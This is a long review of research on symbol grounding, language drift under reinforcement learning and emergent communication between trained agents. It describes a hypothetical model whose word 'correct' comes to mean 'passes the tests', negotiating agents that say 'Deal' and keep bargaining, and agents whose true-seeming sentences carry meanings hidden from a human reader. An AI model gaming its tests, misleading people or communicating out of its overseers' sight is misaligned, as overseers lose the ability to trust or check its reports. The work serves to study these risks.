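The philosophical arguments don't explain how a model might connect a word with what is going on around it. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, using small models they trained from scratch on transcripts of conversations with young children. The transcripts included notes about what people were doing. For example, a transcript might describe a child taking a book from her mother and then record what they said.

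The researchers gave every word two separate tokens, one for the notes and one for speech. To the model, "book" in a note and "book" in speech were as different as "book" and "giraffe". It could learn that the two belonged together only from how people used them.

In the test, the model might read a note that a child asked for a new book, and then the child's words "I love this". The researchers measured the model's *surprisal* at the next spoken word, "book", calculated in the same way as the pretraining loss. They then changed "book" to "toy" in the note and measured the surprisal at the spoken word "book" again. They call the average difference the *grounding information gain*. If the model gave "book" a probability of 0.10 after the matching note and 0.02 after the note about a toy, the surprisals would be 2.30 and 3.91, and the gain would be 1.61. They averaged over 100 common nouns,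 with ten contexts for each noun and the 99 other nouns as mismatches. None of these contexts occurred in the training data.

The gain grew during training in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and in Mamba-2, a newer design that processes text through a running internal state. It hardly appeared in LSTMs, an older type of network that also keeps a running state. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because LSTMs compress earlier text and have no good way to look up a particular item in it later. Mamba-2 also compresses earlier text, so compression can't be the whole explanation.

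A model might show a gain only because the two tokens for a word often occur near each other. To check this, the researchers measured how well the frequency of such pairings predicted each noun's gain. In transformers and Mamba-2, the predictions improved at first and then got worse while the gain continued to grow, so later learning seems to have gone beyond counting pairs. In the LSTMs, the predictions kept improving, but the gain stayed small.

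In 12-layer transformers, the connection depended mostly on the middle layers. Some attention heads in layers 3 and 4, which Wu and colleagues call *gather heads*, collected information at the noun in the note. *Aggregate heads*, mostly around layers 7 and 8, carried information from that noun to the position just before the spoken word. The researchers then disabled each kind in turn and compared the effect with the effect of disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads.

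| Heads disabled | Surprisal in the intact model | With these heads disabled | With random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather heads, written notes | 4.77 | 4.69 | 4.79 |
| Aggregate heads, written notes | 4.77 | 5.62 | 4.76 |
| Aggregate heads, images | 7.69 | 8.96 | 8.11 |

Only the aggregate heads had much effect. With natural logarithms, the rise from 4.77 to 5.62 means the typical probability of the right word fell from about 0.8% to 0.4%. Even the intact model usually gave the word a low probability, unsurprisingly, since a child could love many things. The result shows that the note influences the model's choice of word through these heads, but not that the model names objects reliably.

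The last row of the table comes from a version with photographs and conversations about them. A separate vision network, trained without text, turned each photograph into numbers. For the mismatched condition, the researchers used an image generator to repaint the part of the photograph that contained the object. The gain was smaller than with written notes, but it grew in the same way. The researchers also found heads of this kind in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a full-sized model that takes images and text, though they didn't systematically test what happens without those heads.

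Wu and colleagues call all of this symbol grounding, but in their main experiment the model only had to connect one symbol with another, because someone had already looked at the scene and written "book" in the notes. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the notes are a proxy, and that the experiment could be described as a study of how models bind symbols together. The image version partly answers this objection, since no one had labelled the photographs for the model. It still doesn't meet Harnad's requirement, because the model can't pick the book up or discover that what looks like a book is an empty box.

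Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions fit the image version rather better. Books cause the patterns in the photographs, and training strengthened the aggregate heads because the information they carry helps predict what people say. It is harder to decide whether the heads' function is to track books or to track what people call books. This distinction matters little for conventional use unless people are wrong about what they see.

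### What perception adds

Harnad would expect a model with access to images to be closer to grounding than one trained only on text. Coelho Mollo and Millière think images are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. They imagine an implant that records everything a person senses and does from birth, and a model that learns from millions of these recordings to predict the next few seconds of a life. The model would connect "dog" with barking, fur and the movements of throwing a stick. But if having only text cuts a language model off from the world, having only recordings would cut this model off too. They accept that the recordings contain much more information about the world than text does, and that the model would probably talk better as a result.

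There is some evidence about which words this would affect. In 2025, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared human and language-model ratings of about 4,400 words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*. The models agreed with people most on features that don't involve the senses or movement, such as how pleasant a word is, less on sensory features, and least on features connected with moving the body. Models that had also learned from images were closer to people on visual features. The models are now several generations old, and those trained on images also differed from the others in other ways. Rating a word is also different from using it, so a model that misjudges how strongly "rose" involves smell may still apply the word to the right flowers.

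The results suggest that text is a poor substitute for experience in learning what everyone can feel, such as how hard to grip an egg. People seldom write such things down, so a text-only model has less to learn from. It might use "grip" correctly in nearly every sentence and still give bad advice about handling eggs.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think the more interesting recent cases are robots whose training connects what they see with what they do. They mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's models, which learn from images, language, the positions of the robot's joints and records of its movements. Training selects some of the models' states because they help the robot choose actions that work. If such a robot used the word "cup" for a bowl, it might also grasp the bowl wrongly, and that mistake wouldn't depend on anyone's opinion about the word.

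### After pretraining

The evidence from text supports the claim that a model doesn't have to reinvent human words, and that at the end of pretraining it uses most of them roughly as the writers of its training text did. Neither the octopus argument nor the replies to it imply that the model will keep doing so. Later training may include little or no human text, and it can reward the model for something other than ordinary usage.

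Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that a model's states are about the world but divide it up in ways that don't match human concepts. Their account gives a reason to expect this after fine-tuning. They see fine-tuning as the clearest case in which selection gives a model's states content, but that content depends on what determined success during training. Suppose a model learns the word "correct" from programmers who use it for programs that do what they should, and further training then rewards the model whenever its program passes a fixed set of tests. The state that leads it to write "correct" could come to track whether the program will pass those tests. For most programs this would make no difference, but readers who took the word in its ordinary sense would be misled about programs that pass the tests and still don't work.

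## The argument that powerful learning drives symbols away from convention

The model that came to write "correct" for any program that passes its tests had a flawed reward, because the tests missed some faults. A more general argument holds that words can lose their ordinary meaning even when the reward is perfect. It has four premises:

1. Training rewards results, and not the words that lead to them.
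2. Many codes would lead to the same results.
3. A strong learner can move from one of these codes to another.
4. Some of these codes would serve the learner better than ordinary language does.

The first two premises support the weak conclusion that nothing in the reward keeps the meanings of words fixed. The stronger conclusion, that meanings will change, also requires the other two premises.

In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the loss depends directly on the words themselves, so the argument applies mainly to the chain of thought in outcome-based reinforcement learning. The weak conclusion is hard to deny there, since even ten signals allow millions of equally good codes.

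It is less obvious that a learner can move from one code to another. A reasoning model reads the notes it writes. If it began to write "red" for "this case is finished" but kept reading the word as a colour, it would make mistakes, and training would discourage the new use. A new use can spread only if the model can already more or less read it. Abbreviations, like Matthew's "CER" for cereal, and extended meanings of existing words are easier to read in this way than arbitrary signs like Kate's tipped bottle.

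Some evidence suggests that other codes could be better for a model. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) cites work by Zhu and colleagues, who prompted language models to compress text into a form that people can't read but the models could still use with little loss. A model with a limit on the length of its reasoning might gain from writing this way.

Training on successful attempts favours a private shorthand only if the shorthand succeeds more often than plain English. Suppose a model reasons in English in 99% of its attempts and in shorthand in 1%, and each round of training teaches it to produce more attempts like the successful ones. If both styles succeed half the time, the successful attempts are still 99% English. Only chance can then change the proportions, and the reward would not reverse such a change. If the shorthand succeeds 90% of the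 time and English 50%, the ratio of shorthand to English grows by a factor of 1.8 in each round. After eight rounds the shorthand is more common, assuming the success rates stay the same.

### A definition of language drift

Sullivan and Koller's preprint, from October 2026, gives the argument a mathematical form. They treat a model as a probability distribution π over pairs of a chain of thought z and an answer y, given a prompt x. P is the distribution of what people would write. Nobody can compute P, but the proofs only require that it exists. They define language drift as

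LD(π) = E_x [ Σ P(z, y | x) · ln( P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x) ) ]

The sum is the KL divergence of the model from human language for one prompt, and E_x averages it over the prompts people write. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

This measure weights each text by how often people write it, so it is large when a model has almost stopped writing something that people write fairly often. Suppose people write two ordinary solutions to a problem with probability 0.5 each, and a model writes the first with probability 0.99. The divergence is

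0.5 · ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61 nats.

If the model writes the first solution with probability 0.9999, the divergence is about 3.91 nats. The divergence grows without limit as the probability of the second solution approaches zero, even though every word the model writes is ordinary English.

A model might write exactly as people do half the time and in an unreadable private code the other half. It would give each human text half the probability it should, so its divergence would be about ln 2, or 0.69 nats. By this measure, it would be closer to human language than the model that always writes good English.

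Low drift is more informative than high drift, which doesn't show that any word has changed its meaning. By Pinsker's inequality, a drift of 0.02 nats means that the model's probability for any set of texts differs from people's by at most 0.1 on average, which indicates fairly ordinary usage.

### Three theorems

Sullivan and Koller represent a run of outcome-based reinforcement learning as any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls. They represent a run of supervised fine-tuning as any sequence of models whose average loss on a target distribution of examples never rises.

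According to Theorem 1, reinforcement learning permits unbounded drift. The proof mixes the starting model with an imaginary one that always writes the chain of thought people would be least likely to write, then gives the best answer. As the imaginary model's share approaches 1, the reward doesn't fall, but the probability of every other chain of thought approaches zero, so the drift grows without limit. The proof doesn't depend on the text being strange, because it works just as well if the imaginary model always writes the *most* likely human chain of thought.

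Whether the measure is unbounded also depends on its direction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, contrasts this direction with the reverse, which averages over what the model writes. In the reverse direction, the model that prefers one of two ordinary solutions never scores above 0.69 nats, while the model with the private code scores very high. The reverse measure therefore seems closer to what people worry about. But Sullivan and Koller assume a finite number of possible texts, each with some chance of coming from a person, so the reverse measure is bounded under any kind of training. The bound would be enormous, so it affects how the theorem is stated more than the worry behind it.

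**Theorem 2.** For any starting model and target distribution, drift under supervised fine-tuning has a finite upper limit. This is because the loss can't rise, and a model that almost never wrote something in the target would have a very large loss. Suppose the target contains the two ordinary solutions equally often, and the starting model writes the first 80% of the time. Later models must write it between 20% and 80% of the time, so their drift never exceeds 0.22 nats. A reward for correct answers would let the same model write the first solution 99.99% of the time.

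A finite limit on drift doesn't guarantee that a model will use words with their ordinary meanings. If nearly all the examples have "red" and "blue" swapped, a model that fits them well will use both words wrongly, even though its drift is finite.

Theorem 3 is that for any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher maximum reward. The model with the highest possible reward always gives the answer most likely to be right. People sometimes give answers that this model never gives, so its drift is infinite. Any model with finite drift could get more reward by becoming slightly more like it.

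How much a cap reduces reward is a separate question. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and a model writes exactly as they do except that it is correct more often.

| Model's accuracy | Language drift |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 nats |
| 99% | 0.14 nats |
| 99.99% | 0.60 nats |
| 99.9999% | 1.06 nats |

Most of the possible improvement needs very little drift, and in this example the drift consists entirely of making fewer mistakes than people do.

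Sullivan and Koller grant that the drift in Theorem 3 can be entirely in the answers, but argue that it would still be language drift. On a task that people usually fail, they argue, a model that kept the human chains of thought but gave right answers would be drawing good conclusions from bad reasoning, so its words would no longer have their usual meanings. That is plausible for such a model, but a model doesn't have to keep the bad reasoning. It could write correct reasoning in plain English, like a mathematician who solves a problem no one else has solved. Its drift would be high because people rarely write the solution, but its words would keep their meanings.

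The theorems support the weak conclusion that rewarding results doesn't by itself keep a model's text close to human text. They don't show that words will change their meanings, or that keeping ordinary meanings lowers reward. Sullivan and Koller say that reinforcement learning allows drift but doesn't by itself cause it, and that they haven't established how quickly drift must rise with reward.

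### An experiment with three small models

They hypothesise that drift is a side effect of discovering new behaviour. When a model can't solve a task with behaviour it already has, training has to find new behaviour, and new ways of using language may come with it. If this is right, usage could change without any benefit, so the strong conclusion doesn't need the premise that other codes serve the model better.

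To test this, Sullivan and Koller trained three base models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with written solutions. They ran each training method on each model with five different random seeds, for a total of 30 runs. The models were weak enough that school mathematics was a new kind of task for at least some of them.

Before training, the models answered a question and then went on to invent further questions and answers. The researchers therefore scored the first and last answers separately. A model with many correct first answers can already solve the problems and mostly needs to learn when to stop.

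They measured legibility because they couldn't measure drift directly. They cut each chain of thought at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and showed the partial text, without the question, to three small chat models. These readers had to predict the final answer the trained model had given, whether or not that answer was right. In another test, the readers were the other four runs of the same model, trained with the same method.

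| | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer right before training | 6% | 2% | 41% |
| Last answer right before training | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| Accuracy after reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility difference, outside readers | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| The same at similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
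| Legibility difference, other runs as readers | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| The same at similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

The legibility figures are areas under a curve, and a negative figure means the text was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. The figures were negative for Llama and Gemma but not for Qwen. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, because about two-thirds of Qwen's improvement under reinforcement learning came from learning to stop after its answer.

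Separate runs of Llama and Gemma also understood one another less well after reinforcement learning. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run had drifted in its own direction, so even a model trained on the same task might be a poor monitor of another's reasoning. But the result would be the same if the text had become harder for every reader. The difference between the methods was smaller when the readers were other runs than when they were outside readers, which could mean the runs had partly drifted together.

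The models did depend on what they wrote. When the researchers replaced a chain of thought with one of similar length from another question, the probability of the original answer fell for every model. Some of the texts also use words oddly. One problem asks how many friends Amy and Lily made together, if Lily made 50 and Amy made 20 more than Lily. A Gemma model trained with reinforcement learning wrote that "Lily's total friends is 50 + 50 = 100" and then added 20 to reach the correct total of 120. In the ordinary sense of the phrase, Lily's total is 50. The model may have been using the phrase in a different sense, or it may just have put the wrong label on a useful number. To tell which, one would need to see whether it uses the phrase the same way across many problems.

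The legibility test can't settle this either. Suppose one model lists the facts of a problem before it calculates anything, and another calculates from the first line. A reader shown half of each text will guess the second model's answer more easily, even if both models use every word normally. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), which uses one of the designs behind this test, notes that researchers have defined legibility inconsistently. The experiment also compares two trained models with each other. Supervised fine-tuning on clear written solutions may have made its models easier to follow, so the gap doesn't show how far reinforcement learning moved the other models from their starting point.

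Of the three models, only Qwen already had much of the required ability, and it differs from the others in other ways too. Sullivan and Koller also note that they used one dataset and small models, and didn't test Theorem 3. The changes they found were much milder than the illegible reasoning that researchers have reported in some large models. Their readers had been through training that may itself have caused drift. The experiment is suggestive evidence that reinforcement learning on new tasks makes text harder to follow, and rather weak evidence that words change their meanings.

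### Staying near the starting model

Theorem 1 covers every sequence of models in which reward never falls, including many that no training method would produce. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that, among the many ways to solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends towards those closest to the starting model, even without a penalty for moving away from it.

This is because the model learns from its own attempts. Suppose it gives a correct solution in plain English with probability 0.3, a correct solution in a private code with probability 0.001, and a wrong solution otherwise. Keeping only the correct attempts preserves the 300 to 1 ratio, so 99.7% of them are in English. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this filtered distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the original among all distributions that are always correct. They also prove that the usual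 kind of reinforcement learning converges on the closest perfect solution, under conditions that real networks generally don't meet exactly. One condition is that if the network can represent two policies, it can also represent any mixture of them.

One of their experiments resembles the choice between codes. A small network was given pictures of digits and had to name any digit of the same parity, so "4" was a correct response to an 8. Many different labellings were therefore fully correct. Reinforcement learning reached high accuracy while changing the original network much less than supervised fine-tuning on one arbitrary correct labelling did. In further experiments, a language model with three billion parameters learned mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools by reinforcement learning, and its scores on unrelated tests hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning improved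 the new skill but made the old ones worse.

Shenfeld and colleagues also say that supervised fine-tuning can move a model arbitrarily far from where it started. This is compatible with Theorem 2, which limits that distance for each dataset, because a stranger dataset can have a higher limit.

The same tendency appears in individual words. Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, compared a model's predictions before and after reinforcement learning at every position in the text the trained model wrote. The predictions were nearly the same at more than 83% of positions with DAPO, the method Sullivan and Koller used, and at over 98% with a more restrictive method. Where the predictions differed, training had mostly moved probability among words that were already likely under the original model. Supervised fine-tuning changed the predictions at many more positions.

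This is good evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning quickly replaces English with a code, but weaker evidence that every word keeps its meaning, because a few changed words can matter a lot. Inserting a small share of the trained model's choices into the original model's text was enough to recover the accuracy gained in training.

Staying close to the starting model also doesn't protect conventional usage if another code works better. In the earlier calculation, the private shorthand began at 1% and took over in eight rounds, although each round moved the model only as far as the successful attempts required. Small changes can add up over many rounds, because each later round keeps the model close to its state at the start of that round, including any odd usage it has already picked up.

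### Sharpening and new behaviour

A related objection is that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to do what it could already do, an effect researchers call *sharpening*. If so, a trained model reasons in ways the starting model had largely learned from human text.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses probably don't explain this, because when the researchers read the reasoning for 25 very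 hard problems that an original model had solved, they found a sound solution to 24 of them.

They also found that the original model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, although they checked solutions to only two problems. Training a small model on a stronger model's reasoning did expand the range of problems it could solve. On this evidence, a model is more likely to learn new ways of reasoning from another model's text than from its own rewarded attempts.

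Sharpening counts as meaningful drift under Sullivan and Koller's definition, although they say that no meaningful drift occurs when training only sharpens existing behaviour. The model that wrote one of two ordinary solutions 99% of the time is an example. The narrower range of solutions that Yue and colleagues observed would also count. The hypothesis makes more sense if "drift" means a loss of legibility, but the theorems are not about legibility.

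The main evidence against pure sharpening comes from longer training. Sullivan and Koller cite ProRL, a method by Liu and colleagues that continues reinforcement learning for thousands of steps, as evidence that models develop new behaviour on new tasks. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), who include several of ProRL's developers, compared its models with their starting model question by question. One ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but never solved 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. Most of the gains were outside mathematics. On three kinds of puzzle, another ProRL model still led with the largest number of attempts tested. On a hard graph-colouring task, it was right 96% of the time on the first attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.

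In *BroRL* (2025), Liu, Lu and colleagues report that ProRL's gains levelled off after about 3,000 steps, and that performance improved again when they raised the number of attempts per problem during training from 16 to 512. Training on a model's own attempts can reward a solution only after the model has produced it. If a model finds a solution once in 1,000 attempts, 16 attempts will include it 1.6% of the time and 512 attempts about 40% of the time. Using more computing power to make more attempts therefore makes a model more likely to find rare solutions, and it would do the same for rare ways of using words.

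Later results suggest that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the model it starts from. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that it produced sharpening when the model had already studied solutions to the same questions, but widened the range of problems solved when it began directly from a partly pretrained model. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that, after training, a model could solve some problems it had previously failed in 256 attempts, but could no longer solve some others. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training builds new abilities by combining simpler skills.

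Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found that the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9% during training. They take this as proof that the knowledge was already there, whereas others would count it as new ability. Reinforcement learning seems mostly to sharpen a model's performance on tasks it can already do, and sometimes to find new solutions to tasks it can't. Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones.

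Neither effect determines whether a model keeps using words conventionally. A model could find a new way to colour a graph and explain it in ordinary terms. Sharpening could make an odd usage common if the starting model occasionally used a word that way and happened to succeed when it did.

### When people are part of the reward

The argument fails at its first premise if the result itself depends on a person understanding the words. For example, a model that earns its reward by explaining a repair to someone who must then carry it out will do badly if it uses "left" for "right". New conventions can still form in such training. Vaduguru and colleagues trained language models to develop efficient shared expressions during a conversation. Sullivan and Koller, who mention this work, point out that the expressions can drift only so far, because a partner has to follow them.

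Training with other models as listeners provides indirect support for this. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that training for correct answers alone lowered the legibility of a model's reasoning by 2.1 points, while training with several different listeners kept it high. Because the listeners were models and another model scored the legibility, the result shows the value of an outside reader more clearly than the value of a human one.

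A human reader gives a model a reason to use words conventionally only where those words affect the reader's judgement. If someone judges a model's repair instructions by following them, the model has a reason to use "left" correctly in the instructions, but not in the chain of thought it wrote beforehand.

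## Whether agents trained to communicate arrive at conventional symbols

Since the mid-2010s, researchers have trained many groups of networks to send messages to each other, with no people taking part, by rewarding them when they succeed together. They call the result *emergent communication*. The games are based on Lewis's signalling games, but the players are neural networks and the messages can be long.

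A code that develops this way might resemble human language in its structure, with separate symbols for "blue" and "square" or short words for common things, without containing any words that a person would understand.

### Codes invented from nothing

*Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2017) places coloured agents in a flat simulated world with coloured landmarks. An agent's private goal may require another agent to act, such as getting the red agent to go to the blue landmark. Each agent sees the world from its own rotated viewpoint, so it can't just send coordinates. At every step, each agent can send one of 20 symbols, which have no meaning at the start. All the agents share a reward and run copies of the same network, which has a small memory.

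Agents that could send messages had an average reward of −0.39 in testing, compared with −0.92 for agents that couldn't. They developed separate symbols for actions, for landmark colours and, in larger groups, for individual agents. They usually sent the symbol for "go" first, because the listener could then start moving before it received the destination. When there was only one landmark, they never developed a symbol for it.

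The published dialogues contain lines like "GOTO, GREEN", but Mordatch and Abbeel added these English labels themselves to make the dialogues readable. They also gave the agents a reason to keep their vocabulary small. Each time an agent sends symbol k, the reward changes by

ln( n_k / (α + n − 1) ),

where n_k is how often the agents have used that symbol, n is the number of symbols sent so far, and α is a constant. With α = 1 and 1,000 symbols sent, a symbol used 500 times costs 0.69 and one used five times costs 5.3. Rare symbols therefore tend to disappear, and the agents combine the common ones. A lower fixed limit on the vocabulary worked badly, because training got stuck on codes that ran several concepts together. Mordatch and Abbeel think it also helped to train on many different tasks at once.

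Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, thought that results like these made human-like language look too easy to obtain. They trained two LSTM-based agents, Q-BOT and A-BOT. A-BOT sees an object that has one of four colours, four shapes and four styles, which makes 64 possible objects. Q-BOT has to report two of these attributes, such as colour and shape, but A-BOT doesn't know which two. Q-BOT asks two one-symbol questions in turn and gets a one-symbol answer to each. The agents trained on 80% of the objects and reached near-perfect scores on them under every set of restrictions. The researchers then tested them on the other 20%, which had new combinations of attributes.

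When both agents had 64 symbols, A-BOT mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pair of symbols, such as 14 and 31 for a filled red triangle. It could do this because there were 4,096 possible pairs and only 64 objects. Q-BOT got only 25.6% of the unseen objects right, since training had not established pairs for them. When the agents were instead limited to three questions, one for each attribute, and twelve answers, one for each value, A-BOT still used its two answers as a single unit, and the second could be interpreted only alongside the first. Symbols acquired stable meanings only when A-BOT had four answers and no memory of the previous round. Q-BOT then got 74.4% of the unseen objects right.

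With those last restrictions, Kottur and colleagues had more or less designed a game in which only a compositional code could succeed every time. Two answers, each from a set of four, can form 16 combinations, which is also the number of combinations of colour and shape. A perfect code therefore needs all 16 to identify colour and shape, so neither answer can depend on style. Q-BOT must also use one of those two questions when it has to find colour and style. By the same reasoning, the answer to that question can't depend on shape, so it can depend only on colour. This assumes that Q-BOT doesn't choose its second question based on the first answer.

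Even this code wasn't conventional in the human sense. The answer "1" meant blue after one question and triangle after another. As in the simpler signalling games, many other codes would have worked equally well, since there are 3! × (4!)³ = 82,944 ways to assign questions to attributes and answers to values.

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, tested for a simpler property of human languages, the tendency for common words to be short. A speaker network received one of 1,000 inputs and had to tell a listener network which one, in a message of up to 30 symbols. Both were single-layer LSTMs. A few inputs were very common, as a few words are in human language, and the most common input came up 1,000 times as often as the rarest. The researchers analysed only runs in which the listener identified more than 99% of the inputs.

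| Code | Average length, weighted by frequency |
|---|---|
| Shortest possible code with 40 symbols | 2.29 |
| English, 1,000 commonest words | 3.68 |
| Networks, 40 symbols | 29.40 |
| Networks, 40 symbols, with a cost for length | 7.22 |

Without a penalty for length, the networks used nearly the longest messages they could, and gave the longest to the most common inputs. Untrained speakers showed no bias towards long messages, but untrained listeners could tell long messages apart more easily because these produced more distinct internal patterns. When each symbol carried a penalty, the most common inputs got the shortest messages. If the penalty was too high, the networks failed to develop a working code.

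### Symbols from sketches, movements and photographs

The players in the last two experiments received ready-made lists of attributes or inputs. Kubricht, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Grounded Language Acquisition From Object and Action Imagery*, used sketches of 20 kinds of object, such as horses and spoons. A sender described a sketch in ten symbols, and a receiver had to pick it out from 32 images. After training, the sender used only about 30 of the 1,024 available symbols.

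So a small vocabulary can develop without a penalty, but here its symbols didn't have stable meanings. The sender described one seagull with symbol 4 followed by nine instances of symbol 24. The researchers traced which parts of the sketch influenced each symbol, and found that the repeated 24 depended first on the bird's legs, then its body and then its head. They also found that the same symbol worked differently for different kinds of object.

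A program that predicted the kind of object from the ten symbols was right 33% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. This rose to 88% in a second version, which rewarded the networks for matching a sketch with another sketch of the same kind. Kubricht and colleagues attribute the improvement to the extra supervision, as the new reward depended on people having already sorted the sketches into kinds. With images of people's movements, the figures were 55% and 87%.

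Chen, Guo and Yu (2023), in *Emergence of Symbols in Neural Networks for Semantic Understanding and Communication*, trained a network whose "symbols" are lists of 20 numbers. Each list adjusts the network to detect one category of photograph, such as bees or buses. The network then classified pictures as belonging to the category or not, with an accuracy of 69% to 92% depending on the category, compared with 50% for guessing. Categories with similar meanings tended to get similar lists. The arrangement of the lists had a real but fairly loose resemblance to the arrangement of the category names in a standard numerical model of English words, with a correlation of 0.341.

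Two networks trained separately had different lists for the same category. The researchers trained a translator on 99 categories, and one network's translated list for the hundredth then usually enabled the other to recognise it. The networks had therefore developed similar relations between categories but shared no token for any of them. People had chosen the categories, and Chen and colleagues expect that an agent that formed its own through trial and error would develop symbols whose meanings human language doesn't constrain.

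### Negotiators that start from English

If agents that start from nothing have no reason to arrive at human words, the obvious remedy is to teach them human words first and then reward them. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) did this with negotiation in *Deal or No Deal?*. Two agents had to divide books, hats and balls that were worth different amounts to each. The agents, both recurrent networks, first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people and then practised negotiating for points.

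The researchers let only one of the two practising agents learn, because updating both "led to divergence from human language". They also returned to the human dialogues after every four rounds of reward training. They had changed a faulty training method, and they didn't claim that the drifting agents had agreed on any new meanings. News stories later that year nevertheless said that Facebook had shut down machines that had invented their own language.

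Some divergence remained even with one agent fixed. The researchers measured it by *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between when predicting what people wrote. Perplexity rose from 5.47 to 5.86 after reward training. They note that the increase might reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English, and most of the new sentences they read were fluent.

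The word "deal" changed in a more telling way. The agents that bargained hardest, which also simulated the rest of the conversation before they spoke, sometimes began a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated their human partners. In the human dialogues, these words usually came near the end, and the other person seldom went on bargaining. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned to expect the same response. They still used "deal" as an English word about agreements, but people could not rely on it as a commitment.

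### Drift in form, in meaning and in use

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) distinguishes several ways an agent's English can go wrong. In the paper's game, a speaker sees two cartoon scenes and describes one so that a listener can pick it out. People had written captions for the scenes, such as "Mike is scared of the bear". The researchers trained speakers in several ways and tested each on pairs of similar-looking scenes, with both its own listener and human listeners.

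| How the speaker learned | Success with its own listener | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, no English | 98% | 50% |
| Human captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Human captions, then reward | 82% | 62% |
| Captions and reward together, reward weighted more | 94% | 71% |
| Captions first, then reward only for choosing among its own captions | 83% | 86% |

People who played with the speaker that had no English could only guess. The speaker in the third row was trained in the way closest to how developers train language models now. Reward made it slightly better with its partner and much worse with people. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) recounts that Lee, Cho and Kiela found substantial drift of the same sort in 2019, in agents that first learned human language and then trained for a reward unrelated to language.

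*Structural drift* is a change in the form of the messages. The speaker in the third row described one scene as "it is camping camping", and kept repeating the last word. Lazaridou and colleagues measured this drift by the log probability that an ordinary language model assigns to the message. It was about −9 for the speaker that had only learned captions and −442 for the speaker in the third row.

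*Semantic drift* is a change in meaning, so that a grammatical message no longer fits the picture, as when one speaker used "tree" for the ground. It is measured here by the log probability that a model gives the message when it also sees the picture, or by the overlap between the message and what people wrote about the same picture.

In *pragmatic drift*, the listener infers something from the message that a person wouldn't. Lazaridou and colleagues estimated it by subtracting the success rate with people from the success rate with the trained listener. To test whether it could occur without the other two kinds of drift, they limited the speaker to captions that people had written for the target scene, so every message was true and in good English.

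| What reward training could change | Own listener | People |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of caption | 88% | 92% |
| Also how the speaker processes images | 92% | 90% |
| Also how the listener processes images | 96% | 88% |

When training could change more of the two networks, they understood each other better, but people understood the speaker less well. In one game, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both scenes, so a person could only guess which scene it meant, but the listener chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues conclude that the sentence had a meaning particular to the two networks, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the picture had a certain brightness.

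True English sentences leave plenty of room for a pact like this. Picking one of two scenes takes one bit of information. A choice among five captions can carry up to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, whatever the captions mean. "Hat" in this example would count as approximately conventional, because nobody who reads it in the ordinary sense is misled about hats. They just miss part of the message. Someone who supervises agents by reading what they write could therefore find every sentence accurate and still not know what the agents had told each other. (Agents might also hide messages deliberately, which is a different problem.)

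### Language models as the players

All these networks are tiny by current standards. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of communication between language models, notes that emergent-language studies have typically trained relatively small networks together with their messages, whereas a language model has already learned a great deal before it begins communicating.

Some researchers have now replaced the small networks with language models whose weights stay fixed, so any code has to develop in the text or records the models receive. According to *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026), the earliest such study used one model, Llama-3-70B, as both speaker and listener. Earlier work found that the design of the agents' memory changed their codes, and *From Signals to Structure* (2026) likewise treats memory design as what drives language to emerge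 in such agents. Memory also mattered for A-BOT, though its memory was inside the network.

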